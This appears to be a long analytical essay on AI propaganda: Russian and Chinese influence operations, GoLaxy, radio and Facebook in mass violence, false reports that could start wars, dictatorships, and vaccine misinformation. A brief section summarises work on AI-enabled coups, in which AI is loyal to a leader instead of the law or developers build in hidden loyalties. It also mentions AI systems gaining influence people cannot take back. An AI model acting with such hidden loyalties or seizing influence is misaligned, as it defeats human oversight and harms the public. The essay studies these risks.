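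KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) describes how the videos spread. An X account with few followers, created the month before, posted them. A network of 15 accounts that Linvill identified as bots immediately shared the post. About twelve hours later, three accounts with large followings, which had spread the operation's stories before, posted one of the videos. Smaller accounts then pushed those posts into replies to politicians and journalists. Within 24 hours the video had about 857,000 views. By late the next day X had suspended the original account and one of the large ones, and the other two had deleted their posts.

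One post had more than 1.3 million views by a later count, according to IBTimes UK's *Russia-Linked AI Fakes Steal Real Americans' Identities To Target Democratic Senate Candidates* (2026). Another video, made to look like a newscast, targeted Sherrod Brown, a Democratic candidate in Ohio, and attributed invented claims to a real person who had been his intern. Hany Farid, an expert on faked media at Dartmouth College, thought AI had probably generated or altered the video but called it a fairly low-tech fake.

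AI plays a narrow part in this method. Linvill says Storm-1516 typically uses real actors and swaps their faces with AI, so the operation still has to hire people and write scripts. The face swaps help hide who the actors are and make it easy to impersonate a real person. The large accounts then spread the videos, and at least one of those accounts has advertised for paid partnerships.

The view counts for the Talarico videos are much higher than the 57 views of Rybar's weakest tweet, but they don't measure changed votes. X's count doesn't separate Texas voters from other viewers, and it includes people who scrolled past, people who watched to debunk the video, and possibly automated accounts. Someone who believed the accusation may have been planning to vote Republican anyway. Finding an effect on votes would require a study like that of Eady and colleagues, which came out seven years after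 the Russian posts it examined. The Talarico figures all date from before the 2026 vote, and they show only that a fabricated claim can reach a large audience within a day.

The operation may not have needed to make anyone switch parties. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, thought the aim was to create a sense of chaos, and Linvill thinks Russia's main concern is American support for Ukraine. The result of a Senate race wouldn't show whether the operation had achieved either aim. Steinfeld describes a second Russian operation running at the same time, Doppelgänger, whose posts suggested that American support for Israel was crumbling. X reported in mid-October that it had suspended more than 13,000 accounts linked to suspected Russian, Iranian and Chinese campaigns. That figure reflects the effort made by the campaigns and by X, but it doesn't measure how many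 people the posts persuaded.

### Campaigns that almost nobody saw

Some of China's influence operations are among the best-staffed and least successful on record. In October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. Takaichi had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. The plan involved fake accounts, complaints to politicians from people posing as foreign residents, and anger over American tariffs. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

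OpenAI then searched for the campaign's hashtag and found YouTube videos with no more than four views each and tweets that mostly had no engagement. The most popular meme on Pixiv, a Japanese site for artists, had 108 views. The search probably missed some material, since the user wrote that platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days. But there was no sign that the Japanese public had noticed the campaign.

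The same user's reports described a much larger effort, with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and more than 100 tactics. Many of these aimed to pressure and silence Chinese dissidents at home and abroad. Even four views may be enough for that purpose if the targeted dissident is one of the viewers. OpenAI says this outreach allegedly had large effects, but the allegation comes from the people who carried it out.

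OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) and related publications describe two more campaigns of Chinese origin. One attacked the building of data centres in the United States, and the other criticised American tariffs. Operators posing as Americans and Chinese immigrants encouraged an influencer to make material critical of the United States, a tactic that seemed new to OpenAI. The operators also used ChatGPT to write code for logging in to many accounts automatically. OpenAI rated the campaigns 1 and 2, and CyberScoop found little evidence that people outside the operators' own networks paid attention. CyberScoop adds that OpenAI wants to build data centres and so is not neutral about them. In this case, though, the company did not claim that foreigners were behind the opposition to them.

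A campaign can also look popular when it isn't. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a network that had 25,000 likes across two TikTok videos and usually got about 10,000 views per tweet on its main X account. The network had written many of the comments itself with ChatGPT. OpenAI rated it at the low end of Category 3 if the figures were authentic, and would have rated it lower if they were not. Fake engagement could also mislead a propagandist whose software learned from live reactions, because the software might end up choosing messages that his own bots liked.

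### GoLaxy and the missing simulated audience

Leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company, describe the system that comes closest to what researchers fear. Brett Benson and Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University made the documents public in August 2025. According to *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026), GoLaxy collects data from social media, builds profiles of the people it wants to influence, and engages them through AI personas that adapt to them. The company calls its technology the Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro.

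The documents list at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures. According to The Record, they also cover thousands of right-wing influencers. The researchers say the company has already run campaigns in Taiwan and in Hong Kong, where it allegedly tried to influence opinion on the 2020 national security law. Schneier's *Details About Chinese Surveillance and Propaganda Companies* quotes the researchers' view that active use appeared to be confined to the Indo-Pacific, so the American profiles are at most evidence of preparation.

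A research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded the company GoLaxy in 2010. Defense One (2025) reports that documents suggest GoLaxy has worked with senior intelligence, party and military bodies, but that nobody has publicly confirmed direct government control. GoLaxy denies planning to use its tools for influence operations against American leaders, according to The Cipher Brief's *Lawmakers ‘Bullseye and Bait’ in AI-Driven Deepfake Campaigns*.

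There are good reasons to discount the claims in the documents. According to the AI Incident Database's account of reporting by The New York Times, GoLaxy privately claims that it can reshape public opinion on behalf of the Chinese government. GoLaxy sells propaganda to a government, so it would make this claim whether or not it was true. The Russian operators took credit for other people's work, and the Iranian ones used a deceptive calculation to report their reach on social media. No published measurement shows how well GoLaxy's profiles and personas work, if they work at all. The experiments on personalisation suggest that tailoring an argument to a target's psychology would make it little more persuasive than a good general argument.

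There is no public evidence that GoLaxy tests its messages on simulated people before sending them. Its personas adapt to real people's behaviour, as in the last step of the treaty example. Adding a simulated audience would not be hard, because a profile of someone's values, fears and politics already contains most of what a current language model needs to play that person.

No influence operation is publicly known to have used the full loop, from simulated audience to deployment. Each part is in use or on sale somewhere, and US Special Operations Command has said it wants a simulated audience. Everything known about how well the loop works still comes from laboratory studies.

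One reason may be that operators don't need it. Their hardest problem is getting people to see their messages, and testing on a simulated audience doesn't give them an account with 600,000 followers. A unit in Russia or Iran that can satisfy its superiors with inflated figures may also have little reason to pay for messages that work better. A government that measured real changes in opinion and rewarded staff for them would have much more use for the loop, and would probably run it more quietly.

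### Why successful operations may be missing from the record

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, judges that people have used AI for manipulation in the real world, though not yet widely, and that this use may grow as AI improves. The report predates the operations of October 2026, which don't clearly contradict it. Those operations reached further than earlier ones, but mainly by old methods. CFR's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reaches a similar conclusion about another Russian campaign, finding that AI sped up foreign information operations but did not wholly revolutionise them.

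Both judgements rest on operations that somebody caught. OpenAI could read about the Peruvian schools because the operators used ChatGPT to write reports on their successes, and Linvill remarks that this shortcut helped get them caught. If they had written the reports themselves, the story might have remained an odd item in a Polish newspaper. The Chinese user's reports mention DeepSeek and Qwen, which the operation ran on its own machines, where no AI company can see the output. Bans can even push operators to run models this way.

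If careless operations are easier to catch, the known cases could greatly understate the share of operations that are careful. Suppose investigators catch half of all careless operations but only one in twenty careful ones, and that 29 of the 30 they have caught were careless. There would then be about 58 careless operations and 20 careful ones in total, so careful operations would make up about 3 per cent of the known cases but about 26 per cent of the real ones. Nobody knows the true detection rates, and careful operations may fail too, so these numbers are only an illustration.

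However, propaganda aimed at a mass audience works only if many people see it, and the more people see it, the more likely a journalist or a rival is to ask where it came from. Researchers linked the Talarico videos to Storm-1516 within days. Opinion polls would also show a sudden ten-point swing against a defence treaty, even if nobody could find the cause. Operations that target a few hundred officials, or that move opinion by half a point a year, could escape both kinds of detection, and so could a government that slants the chatbots its own citizens use.

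## Could AI propaganda set off mass killing or war?

Propaganda has contributed to mass killing before, but only as one of several causes. War, by contrast, can start when a single leader believes a false report and orders an attack. In the best-known close calls, somebody checked the report in time.

For propaganda to end in mass killing, roughly five things have to happen.

1. A government or armed group wants to attack part of the population.
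2. Its messages reach people who might take part, through a source they believe.
3. Some of those people conclude that killing is necessary or profitable, or that nobody will punish them for it.
4. They organise, get weapons and recruit others.
5. The police, the army and foreign governments fail to stop them, or join in.

Propaganda does most of its work in the second and third steps. Researchers have come closest to measuring its effect in Rwanda.

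### Hate radio in Rwanda

Between April and July 1994, soldiers, militias and civilians from Rwanda's Hutu majority killed at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a popular station that Hutu hardliners had founded the year before, called Tutsis cockroaches and urged listeners to exterminate them.

The founders probably put their transmitters where they expected a sympathetic audience, so simply comparing places with good and bad reception would be misleading. Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, used Rwanda's hills to get around this problem. Radio engineering software predicted which parts of each village could receive the signal, and Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages within the same commune (a local district), adjusting for altitude, terrain and distance from the transmitter. The remaining differences in reception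 depended mostly on luck, such as whether a hill stood between a village and the transmitter.

Yanagizawa-Drott measured participation by the number of people whom Rwanda's village courts later prosecuted for violence. In simplified form, the calculation for 1,065 villages was

*log(people prosecuted) = β × share of the village with reception + adjustments + error*

A village with full RTLM reception had an estimated 62 to 69 per cent more people prosecuted than a village with none. Few villages had full reception, so the national effect was smaller. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 participants to RTLM, or 10 per cent of all participants. The share was 29 per cent for organised violence, mostly by militias, and 6.5 per cent for violence by people outside such groups. Radio Rwanda, the much less extreme state station, had no detectable effect, so RTLM's content seems to have mattered,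 not just access to a radio signal.

RTLM increased militia violence mostly indirectly. By the estimates, about 16,000 of the 22,000 additional militia participants joined because neighbouring villages had reception. This fits perpetrators' accounts in interviews of militiamen who drove in from surrounding areas to lead the larger attacks.

There are no reliable death counts for individual villages. If deaths were proportional to prosecutions, RTLM caused about 50,000 deaths, but Yanagizawa-Drott calls that assumption speculative. Militias had better weapons and probably did most of the killing, so RTLM's share of the deaths could be closer to 29 per cent than to 10 per cent.

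Some broadcasts stirred up hatred, but others carried practical information. Listeners learned that the new government wanted Tutsis dead, would not punish people who killed or robbed them, and would treat Hutus who refused to join in as accomplices of the enemy. This information could lead people to join the attacks even if they thought no worse of Tutsis than before.

### Was it really the radio?

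The main challenge to this estimate is that data on radio reception don't show who listened. Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, points out that 34 per cent of households owned a radio, although in Yanagizawa-Drott's data only about 20 per cent of the population had reception. People in Zambia and Kenya carried radios to the fields and listened in groups, and Rwandans probably did much the same. One militia member spent his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio to his ear, then climbed down and told people what he had heard.

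Danning also tested how well Yanagizawa-Drott's model predicted which of two villages had more violence. It was right 64.4 per cent of the time with radio reception included and 64.5 per cent without it. This is weaker evidence against an effect of radio than it seems. A typical difference in reception (one standard deviation) changed participation by only 12 or 13 per cent, and villages differed in many other ways, so leaving out a real effect of that size might barely change the predictions. And if people in villages with poor reception heard RTLM anyway, comparing villages would understate the station's effect. Danning gives good reasons to distrust the figure of 10 per cent, but the true figure could be higher or lower.

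In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, Straus reports a survey of 210 confessed perpetrators of the Rwandan genocide in 15 prisons. About 85 per cent of those who answered said radio had not led them to take part, and nobody named it as their main reason. Most often, an official, a local leader or a group of violent men had recruited them face to face.

Straus adds that most of the killing was over by early May, while the most violent broadcasts on record came later. However, only four of the 34 transcripts he analysed are known to date from the worst month. He also cites trial testimony that the transmitter on Mount Muhe was weaker than the one in the capital, whereas Yanagizawa-Drott assumes in his map that it was ten times as powerful.

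Straus still thinks that radio had some effect. The minority who said it had incited them had committed more violence than the others and were more often leaders, though they may have been the most violent people to begin with. His findings can be reconciled with Yanagizawa-Drott's results if RTLM won over a few hardliners who then recruited their neighbours in person. Most participants could then truthfully say that radio had not influenced them, even though fewer would have taken part without it.

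### Facebook in Myanmar

In August 2017, after attacks by Rohingya insurgents, Myanmar's army killed thousands of Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and drove more than 700,000 into Bangladesh. Marzuki Darusman, who chaired the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar, said social media had played a "determining role," according to Time. The mission's report more cautiously called that role "significant," according to Euronews (2018). It described Facebook as a useful instrument for people spreading hate, but said the link between posts and real violence still needed to be examined.

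*‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* (2018), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, stresses that the report also described decades of discrimination against the Rohingya. Much of that happened before Facebook existed. But by 2017 Facebook was effectively the internet in Myanmar, so hateful posts had an audience few websites elsewhere could match.

*Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024), a report by the UN's Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, found that 43 of the Facebook pages used in the campaign formed a single network with clear ties to the military. Investigators found thousands of hateful posts on these pages, many portraying the Rohingya as a threat to Buddhism and to other ethnic groups. Facebook had removed all 43 pages in August 2018, a year after the killing, and had found that 37 of them misrepresented who ran them.

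The army didn't need Facebook to order its soldiers to burn villages. The posts may have mattered more for their effect on everyone else. Danning cites Straus's argument that the organisers of a genocide don't need most people to take part, as long as they don't resist. A campaign that made the public approve of the killing, or ignore it, would have helped the army.

### Hate crime in Germany

The German evidence concerns much less severe violence, but it shows cause and effect more clearly. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, Müller and Schwarz (2019) studied 3,335 anti-refugee incidents between January 2015 and early 2017, about two-thirds of which were property damage. In weeks when the Facebook page of the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD) had many posts about refugees, incidents increased more in places where many people used the page.

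The link disappeared when Facebook failed nationwide or a local internet connection went down. People hostile to refugees presumably stayed hostile during an outage, so access to Facebook seems to have made a difference, beyond any greater hostility those places already had. Müller and Schwarz conclude that social media helps existing hatred spread but does not create it from nothing.

A German law slightly reduced anti-refugee incidents by threatening social networks with fines of up to €50 million for leaving hateful posts online. Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, found that these incidents fell by an extra 1 per cent for each standard deviation increase in a place's AfD Facebook followers per person. A comparison with other countries suggests that the law prevented about 250 hate crimes a year in Germany. It probably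 worked partly by making attacks harder to organise, since the effect was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one person, and social media users' attitudes to refugees did not improve.

### What the violence needed besides propaganda

| | Rwanda, 1994 | Myanmar, 2017 | Germany, 2015–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing conflict | Civil war since 1990 | Decades of discrimination, then insurgent attacks | Dispute over the arrival of more than a million refugees |
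| Armed organisers | Government, army and militias | Army | None on a comparable scale |
| Main channel | The country's most popular radio station | Facebook, which was effectively the internet | Far-right Facebook pages |
| Protection for the victims | Almost none | Almost none | Working police and courts |
| Outcome | At least 500,000 dead | Thousands dead, over 700,000 refugees | Thousands of incidents, mostly property damage |

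Three cases are too few to prove which of these conditions mattered most. But Germany had plenty of online hatred, which led to crimes but not massacres. It had no militias to organise scattered attackers, and the state was not on the attackers' side. In Rwanda, the new government encouraged the killing, and the UN peacekeepers had a weak mandate. Their commander asked for help jamming RTLM's signal, but American officials decided against it. The US Defense Department's estimate of the cost was about $4 million.

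Propaganda can also fail or backfire. Danning cites research finding that Nazi radio increased denunciations of Jews in places with a history of antisemitism but reduced them where antisemitism had been rare. In Rwanda, RTLM's effect was about half as strong where the share of household heads with some primary schooling was six percentage points higher. Yanagizawa-Drott suggests this is because people who could read had access to less extreme newspapers.

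None of these cases reached millions of deaths, but Rwanda had only about seven million people. A genocide that killed the same share of a country of 50 million would kill more than three million.

### What AI would add to mass violence

AI would help most with the content of the propaganda. Reports of atrocities by Tutsi rebels were the most common kind of inflammatory statement on RTLM, but a radio station could only describe them. An AI system could produce a realistic fake video of a massacre in the next village within minutes. It could also add commentary in the local dialect, so a foreign government could stir up a conflict in a country whose languages its staff don't speak. Schroeder and colleagues expect AI swarms to adapt their messages to the culture and fears of each community. They also suggest that swarms could work at the edges of social networks, where mobilisation often begins.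 Tailoring added little in the persuasion experiments, but those did not test it on people close to violence.

Platforms may not remove such material in time. Human Rights Myanmar recently monitored more than 600 hateful posts on Facebook, Telegram and TikTok. Facebook deleted about half of those on its site, but most of the rest stayed up even after the group reported them.

RTLM's authority would be harder for AI to reproduce. Listeners had good reason to believe that the station spoke for the government and that people who killed Tutsis would go unpunished. An anonymous account can't credibly promise that. AI could fake a recording of a governor ordering an attack, but local officials and militia leaders could check whether the order was genuine. A fake account also can't threaten people in person, as a group of armed men can. AI can get people to sign petitions, but that is weak evidence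 that it could get them to kill.

AI therefore seems to help the most dangerous people least. A government ready to murder a minority already has broadcasters, soldiers and officials. A small extremist group would gain much more from cheap, fluent propaganda but would still lack an army. The most worrying case may be an armed group in between, such as a militia with a few thousand fighters and no radio station.

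### Why a tiny average effect can matter

The people whom propaganda makes violent can be too few to show up in its average persuasive effect. For example, if one person in 100,000 would attack a member of some minority in a given year, and a campaign reaching 10 million people raised this to 1.5 in 100,000, there would be 50 more attackers that year.

*additional attackers = people reached × increase in each person's chance of attacking*

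*10,000,000 × 0.000005 = 50*

Fifty more attackers would terrify the minority, but the average effect would be only 0.0005 percentage points. Even experiments totaling 77,000 participants would include only about one potential attacker.

Attackers also influence each other. The sociologist Mark Granovetter illustrated this in 1978 with an imaginary crowd of 100 people. The first person will riot alone, the second will join once one person is rioting, the third once two are, and so on, until all 100 are rioting. If the second person instead waits for two others, the riot stops at one person. The two crowds differ in only one person, so propaganda that swayed that person could determine whether one person riots or 100 do. A synthetic consensus could have a similar effect by convincing hesitant people that others had already started, though people on a real street can see how many others are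 rioting.

This argument could be made about any campaign, because anyone can claim that its effects were too rare for a survey to detect. The studies of Rwanda and Germany avoid this problem by measuring violence directly. They suggest that propaganda can make rare acts more common, but they don't show that a few more attackers will grow into a mass movement. Hardliners in Rwanda could recruit whole communities because the state supported them, whereas a German arsonist was committing a crime that the police would investigate.

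### How a false report could start a war

Fewer people have to believe a false report for it to start a war than for it to set off mass killing. Suppose two states are already close to fighting when a false report of an attack or a threat appears. It may convince a leader directly, anger so many people that the leader feels unable to back down, or confuse officials who have only minutes to decide whether an attack is under way. If the leader acts before anyone has established the truth, the other side may hit back.

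In December 2016, a website published an invented threat by Israel's defence minister to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons if Pakistan sent troops to Syria. The article attributed the threat to a man who had left the post months earlier. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, nevertheless replied on Twitter that Israel was forgetting that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry called the threat fictitious, and the dispute ended. The two countries were not in a crisis, and Asif had only written a tweet, so there was plenty of time to correct the mistake.

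A hoax during a real crisis had more serious consequences. In November 2008, after gunmen from Pakistan attacked Mumbai, a caller posing as India's foreign minister threatened Pakistan's president with war. Pakistan put its air force on high alert. American officials contacted the real minister, who denied making the call, and the alarm passed. The hoax took place long before AI could clone a voice.

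The India–Pakistan fighting of May 2025 shows how false reports can add to public pressure. It lasted four days and followed an attack in which gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. Indian television channels wrongly reported that India's navy had attacked the port of Karachi. A deepfake, a realistic fake made with AI, showed a Pakistani military spokesman admitting the loss of two jets, and social media users passed off video game footage as combat. Such reports can make it harder to stop fighting, because people who believe their country is winning may see a ceasefire as a betrayal.

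But Pakistan's commanders could see that Karachi was not under attack. Senior officers from the two armies agreed a ceasefire by telephone on 10 May, after diplomatic pressure from the United States and other countries. There is no public evidence that any of the false reports changed a military decision, and the real missiles and air strikes were far more dangerous than those reports.

False reports are most dangerous when there is no time to check them. A nuclear missile from a nearby submarine could arrive in about ten minutes. In November 1979, American warning computers showed a large Soviet missile attack because training data had got into the live system. Officers checked the radars and satellites directly, saw no missiles and called off the alert. The same check should expose a fake video of a missile launch, because a video doesn't make anything appear on radar. A fake would be more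 dangerous if it coincided with a real but ambiguous event, such as a missile test or a failure of military communications.

AI makes a deception like the 2008 call easier, since one operator could imitate several officials in several languages at once. It could also lead officials to dismiss a genuine reassurance as a fake. The 2008 false alarm ended because people believed the real minister's denial. In a future crisis, they might not believe a denial unless they could call back on a line they trusted. Tailoring messages to the leader matters more in such a deception than tailoring them to the public, and a foreign intelligence service may have studied the leader's fears and habits for years.

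AI does not change countries' reasons for fighting, or the fact that almost every leader wants to avoid a nuclear war. The known Iranian campaign of 2025 and 2026, for example, was commentary on a conflict that had other causes. But small changes in the risk of war can matter a great deal. If the chance of a nuclear war were 0.1 per cent a year, it would be about 5 per cent over fifty years. If AI fakes raised the yearly chance to 0.2 per cent, the fifty-year chance would be almost 10 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, and nobody knows how much AI fakes would add to the risk.

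## Could AI propaganda entrench rulers, erode public judgement or empower AI systems?

AI propaganda could also do damage over years. It could help a ruler stay in power indefinitely, leave a society too misinformed or divided to cope with some other danger, or give AI systems influence that people can't take back. The evidence is strongest for rulers, because researchers can study past dictatorships, and weakest for AI systems, which have never taken power.

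### What radio did for the Nazis

Rulers who want to entrench themselves through propaganda must first control the main communication channels and shut out rivals. The propaganda must then win people over or convince opponents that resistance is hopeless. The rulers must use this advantage to disable elections and courts, and their system must survive later crises and the death of its leader.

Germany offers unusually good evidence on the value of controlling a mass medium, because control of its radio passed suddenly from the Nazis' opponents to the Nazis. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) describes three periods. Until 1929, radio carried almost no politics. Then Weimar's democratic governments began to use it against extremists and kept the Nazis almost entirely off the air. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the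 Nazis took over the radio and blocked nearly everyone else. Hitler had never spoken on the radio before, but he gave 16 radio speeches in the five weeks before the March election.

Much as Yanagizawa-Drott did for Rwanda, Adena and colleagues compared places with better and worse radio reception, using 958 districts to estimate radio's effect on the Nazi vote. They estimate that radio lowered the Nazi vote share by 4.1 percentage points in September 1930, to 18.2 per cent, and raised it by 2.9 points in March 1933, to 43.9 per cent. By then the Nazis were also arresting Communists and attacking Social Democrats' meetings, but they did this across the country, so it doesn't easily explain why they gained more where reception was good.

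In this case, propaganda did more to secure power than to win it. The Nazis had already won 37.3 per cent of the vote in July 1932 with only three radio appearances in that campaign. Hitler then became chancellor through a deal among conservative politicians, which gave him control of the radio. His speeches before then also seem to have won few votes. *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects* (Selb and Munzert, 2018) found that his public appearances had a negligible effect on Nazi election results between 1927 and 1933. The one exception, according to IFLScience's *Hitler's Inflammatory Campaign Speeches Weren't The Deciding Factor In Nazi Party Rise*, was the presidential run-off of 1932, when his 84-year-old opponent made no public appearances. Hitler's speeches added one or two points in areas where he held rallies, but he lost by 16 points.

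Without the 2.9 points from radio, the Nazis and their nationalist partners might have narrowly missed a majority in 1933, when they won just under 52 per cent between them. But the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, needed two-thirds of the votes. Hitler got those by locking up Communist deputies and winning over the Catholic Centre Party, so a few more votes for the opposition would probably not have stopped him.

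Once the Nazis were in power, radio brought them more party members, but it reduced denunciations of Jews in places where antisemitism had been rare. Adena and colleagues conclude from this backfire that the broadcasts must have worked partly by persuasion. If they had only told listeners that the state would not punish persecution, they would not have reduced denunciations anywhere. The backfire also shows that a monopoly on broadcasting doesn't let a ruler persuade everyone, and the Nazis needed the police for people who heard the message and rejected it.

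### What AI could add to a dictatorship

Dictators have always needed the cooperation of many people. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, and clerks can leak or delay orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this check by replacing these people. They worry about AI systems that are loyal to a head of government instead of the law, systems whose developers built in hidden loyalties, and a small group having sole access to the most capable AI. Persuasion is one of several abilities that could help such a group, alongside planning, hacking and designing weapons.

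Propaganda could help such a coup before, during and after the seizure of power. Beforehand, fabricated evidence of a plot could persuade the public to accept emergency powers. During the coup, officers tend to side with whoever they expect to win, which is why plotters used to capture the radio station early. An AI system could send every garrison a convincing message that all the others had already surrendered. Afterwards, a faked consensus could make opponents think nobody else objects.

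However, the more AI replaces soldiers and officials, the less a ruler needs to persuade them. A dictator whose machines can arrest any protester has little use for propaganda. AI propaganda would therefore matter most while the ruler still depends on people, a period that could be short or last several decades.

Rulers could also use AI to combine propaganda with policing. The Insider reports that language models will let the Chinese authorities search their huge stores of data for signs of discontent and stop protests before people reach the streets. A propaganda office could use the same system to see which complaints were spreading and where. If people were complaining about food prices, officials could respond with subsidies or excuses and deal separately with those who complained loudest.

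The best evidence on AI itself concerns chatbots. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, found that language models answer more favourably about governments in the languages of countries with less press freedom. Commercial models gave more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Governments probably influence the models by controlling what newspapers print, which ends up in the training data, rather than by hacking anything or giving orders to an AI company.

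The comparison between countries shows only a correlation, so the researchers looked more closely at China and found state-produced news in data used to train language models. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs*, they acknowledge that none of their six studies could prove alone that censorship at home can affect chatbots made abroad. Together, the studies make a good case that it can. Citizens of a dictatorship would then lose one way to get a second opinion, though they may still be able to ask the question in English.

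Censorship could also make the ruler's tests of propaganda unreliable. People in a dictatorship have good reason to hide what they think in surveys and online. A simulated public trained on censored newspapers and cautious posts would probably appear more loyal than the real one, and a propaganda office that relied on it could fail to foresee a revolt.

The history of dictatorships gives the strongest reason to doubt that any of this would make tyranny permanent. The Soviet Communist Party controlled the press, schools and broadcasting for about seventy years, yet the Soviet Union collapsed within a few years of the party relaxing that control. Talgatova (2026) reviewed research on information control and concluded that researchers still don't definitively understand its long-term effects on public opinion or the stability of regimes. One difficulty is that governments with strict censorship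 usually have strict policing too, so it is hard to tell which keeps them in power.

The Soviet Union needed huge numbers of censors and informers, and its leaders eventually chose to relax their control. AI could do much of that work at low cost and would not stop out of disillusionment. Whether a tyranny could last permanently depends mainly on whether AI can replace the people who might otherwise refuse to cooperate. Until it can, better propaganda would help a ruler stay in power.

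### How worse judgement could lead to catastrophe

Propaganda can also harm a society when nobody intends to seize power. Suppose false and one-sided material leads many people to distrust reliable sources. A separate danger then appears, such as a pandemic, and people can't agree on what is happening or what to do. The response comes late, and more people die as a result.

The propaganda in this story is a risk factor, and its contribution depends on two quantities:

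*added risk = chance of a dangerous crisis × increase in the chance of mishandling it*

If there were a 20 per cent chance of a crisis in the next fifty years that could kill millions, and poorer public judgement raised the chance of mishandling it from 30 to 35 per cent, the risk of a mishandled crisis would rise by 1 percentage point. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a modest loss of judgement could matter a good deal if serious crises are likely.

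In *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*, Seger and colleagues (2020) call a society epistemically secure if it reliably protects the ways it produces, shares and assesses reliable information. They distinguish adversaries, who mislead people on purpose, from blunderers, who do so by accident. For example, a scientist's careless remark about side effects could start an anti-vaccination campaign. They also describe threats that don't require anyone to intend harm, such as people having more information than they can attend to, and close-knit groups rejecting whatever challenges their views.

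The Star's *The greatest security threat of the post-truth age* (2022) describes their worst case as "epistemic babble", a future in which the public can no longer tell truth from fiction. A later project had experts imagine a banking panic. As Tech Policy Press' *Why crisis resilience depends on epistemic security* retells it, customers can't get into their accounts while false reports and deepfakes spread online, and by evening the financial system is close to collapse. Both projects used workshops on invented crises, which are good for finding weak points but don't measure how likely a collapse is.

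Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, gives the most general version of the argument. Kasirzadeh proposes that smaller harms could accumulate, each making society a little less able to recover, until an ordinary shock causes an irreversible collapse. Most writing about AI and human extinction instead describes a decisive event, such as a superintelligent system turning on humanity. Kasirzadeh illustrates the proposal with a scenario set in 2040, in which several problems make one another harder to fix. Personalised propaganda has made rational public debate nearly impossible, cyberattacks disrupt power grids, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025.

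This shows how propaganda could contribute to a catastrophe without being able to cause one. But the argument is hard to test, because almost any harm can count as one more step toward collapse. It also depends on damage building up faster than societies repair it. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries, but doesn't say where the point of no return would be or how anyone could recognise it. Democracies have recovered from corrupt newspapers, wartime propaganda and waves of conspiracy theories. To show that AI is different, researchers would need to find a lasting decline in how well societies handle real problems, not just more false posts.

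### How many people did vaccine misinformation kill?

The COVID-19 pandemic comes closest to a real test. Vaccines were available, false claims about them were everywhere, and researchers could count the deaths.

*Measuring the impact of COVID-19 vaccine misinformation on vaccination intent in the UK and USA* (Loomba et al., 2021) reports a randomised experiment run before any vaccine was available. Among people who had said they would definitely accept one, seeing misinformation instead of factual information reduced that intention by 6.2 percentage points in Britain and 6.4 in the United States. As in most persuasion experiments, participants had to look at the material.

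Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) accounted for how many people saw such material in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, which combined experiments on 18,725 people with data on how often American Facebook users had viewed 13,206 links about vaccines. Content that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation lowered intentions to get vaccinated by only about 0.05 percentage points per user, because few people saw it. Unflagged content that discouraged vaccination lowered them by about 2.3 points, 46 times as much. Much of it came from mainstream news stories about rare deaths after vaccination. Each piece of flagged misinformation was more harmful to those who read it, but the unflagged stories had a far larger audience.

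A rough calculation can convert these percentages into an estimate of deaths. KFF, an American health research organisation, estimated that vaccination could have prevented about 234,000 COVID-19 deaths in the United States between June 2021 and March 2022. The calculation assumes that a quarter of adults were unvaccinated in that period, that people acted on their intentions, and that those whom Facebook had put off vaccination died at the same rate as other unvaccinated people.

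| Content on Facebook | Drop in intention to vaccinate (points) | Implied share of the preventable deaths | Implied deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged misinformation | 0.05 | 0.2% | about 500 |
| Unflagged content that discouraged vaccination | 2.3 | 9% | about 21,000 |

These figures are crude. Many people who said they were less willing to get vaccinated probably got vaccinated anyway, and the calculation leaves out people who were discouraged by television, politicians and friends. The larger figure is a terrible toll for content on one website, but it is well below the millions of deaths that would count as a catastrophe. It would rise to about a million if a disease were fifty times as deadly to the unvaccinated and people were equally hesitant, but people who saw their neighbours dying would probably be much keener to get a vaccine.

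AI wrote little or none of this material. A propagandist today could use AI to find true but frightening stories and rewrite them for many audiences, and fact-checkers would have no false claim to correct. The propagandist would still need something like a mainstream newspaper's audience.

### Will people stop believing true evidence?

Fakes can do harm even if nobody believes them, because they give people a reason to dismiss what is real. International Security Journal's *Exploring epistemic security* includes a scenario by Seger in which the authorities issue a real warning of a nuclear attack and the public thinks it is fake.

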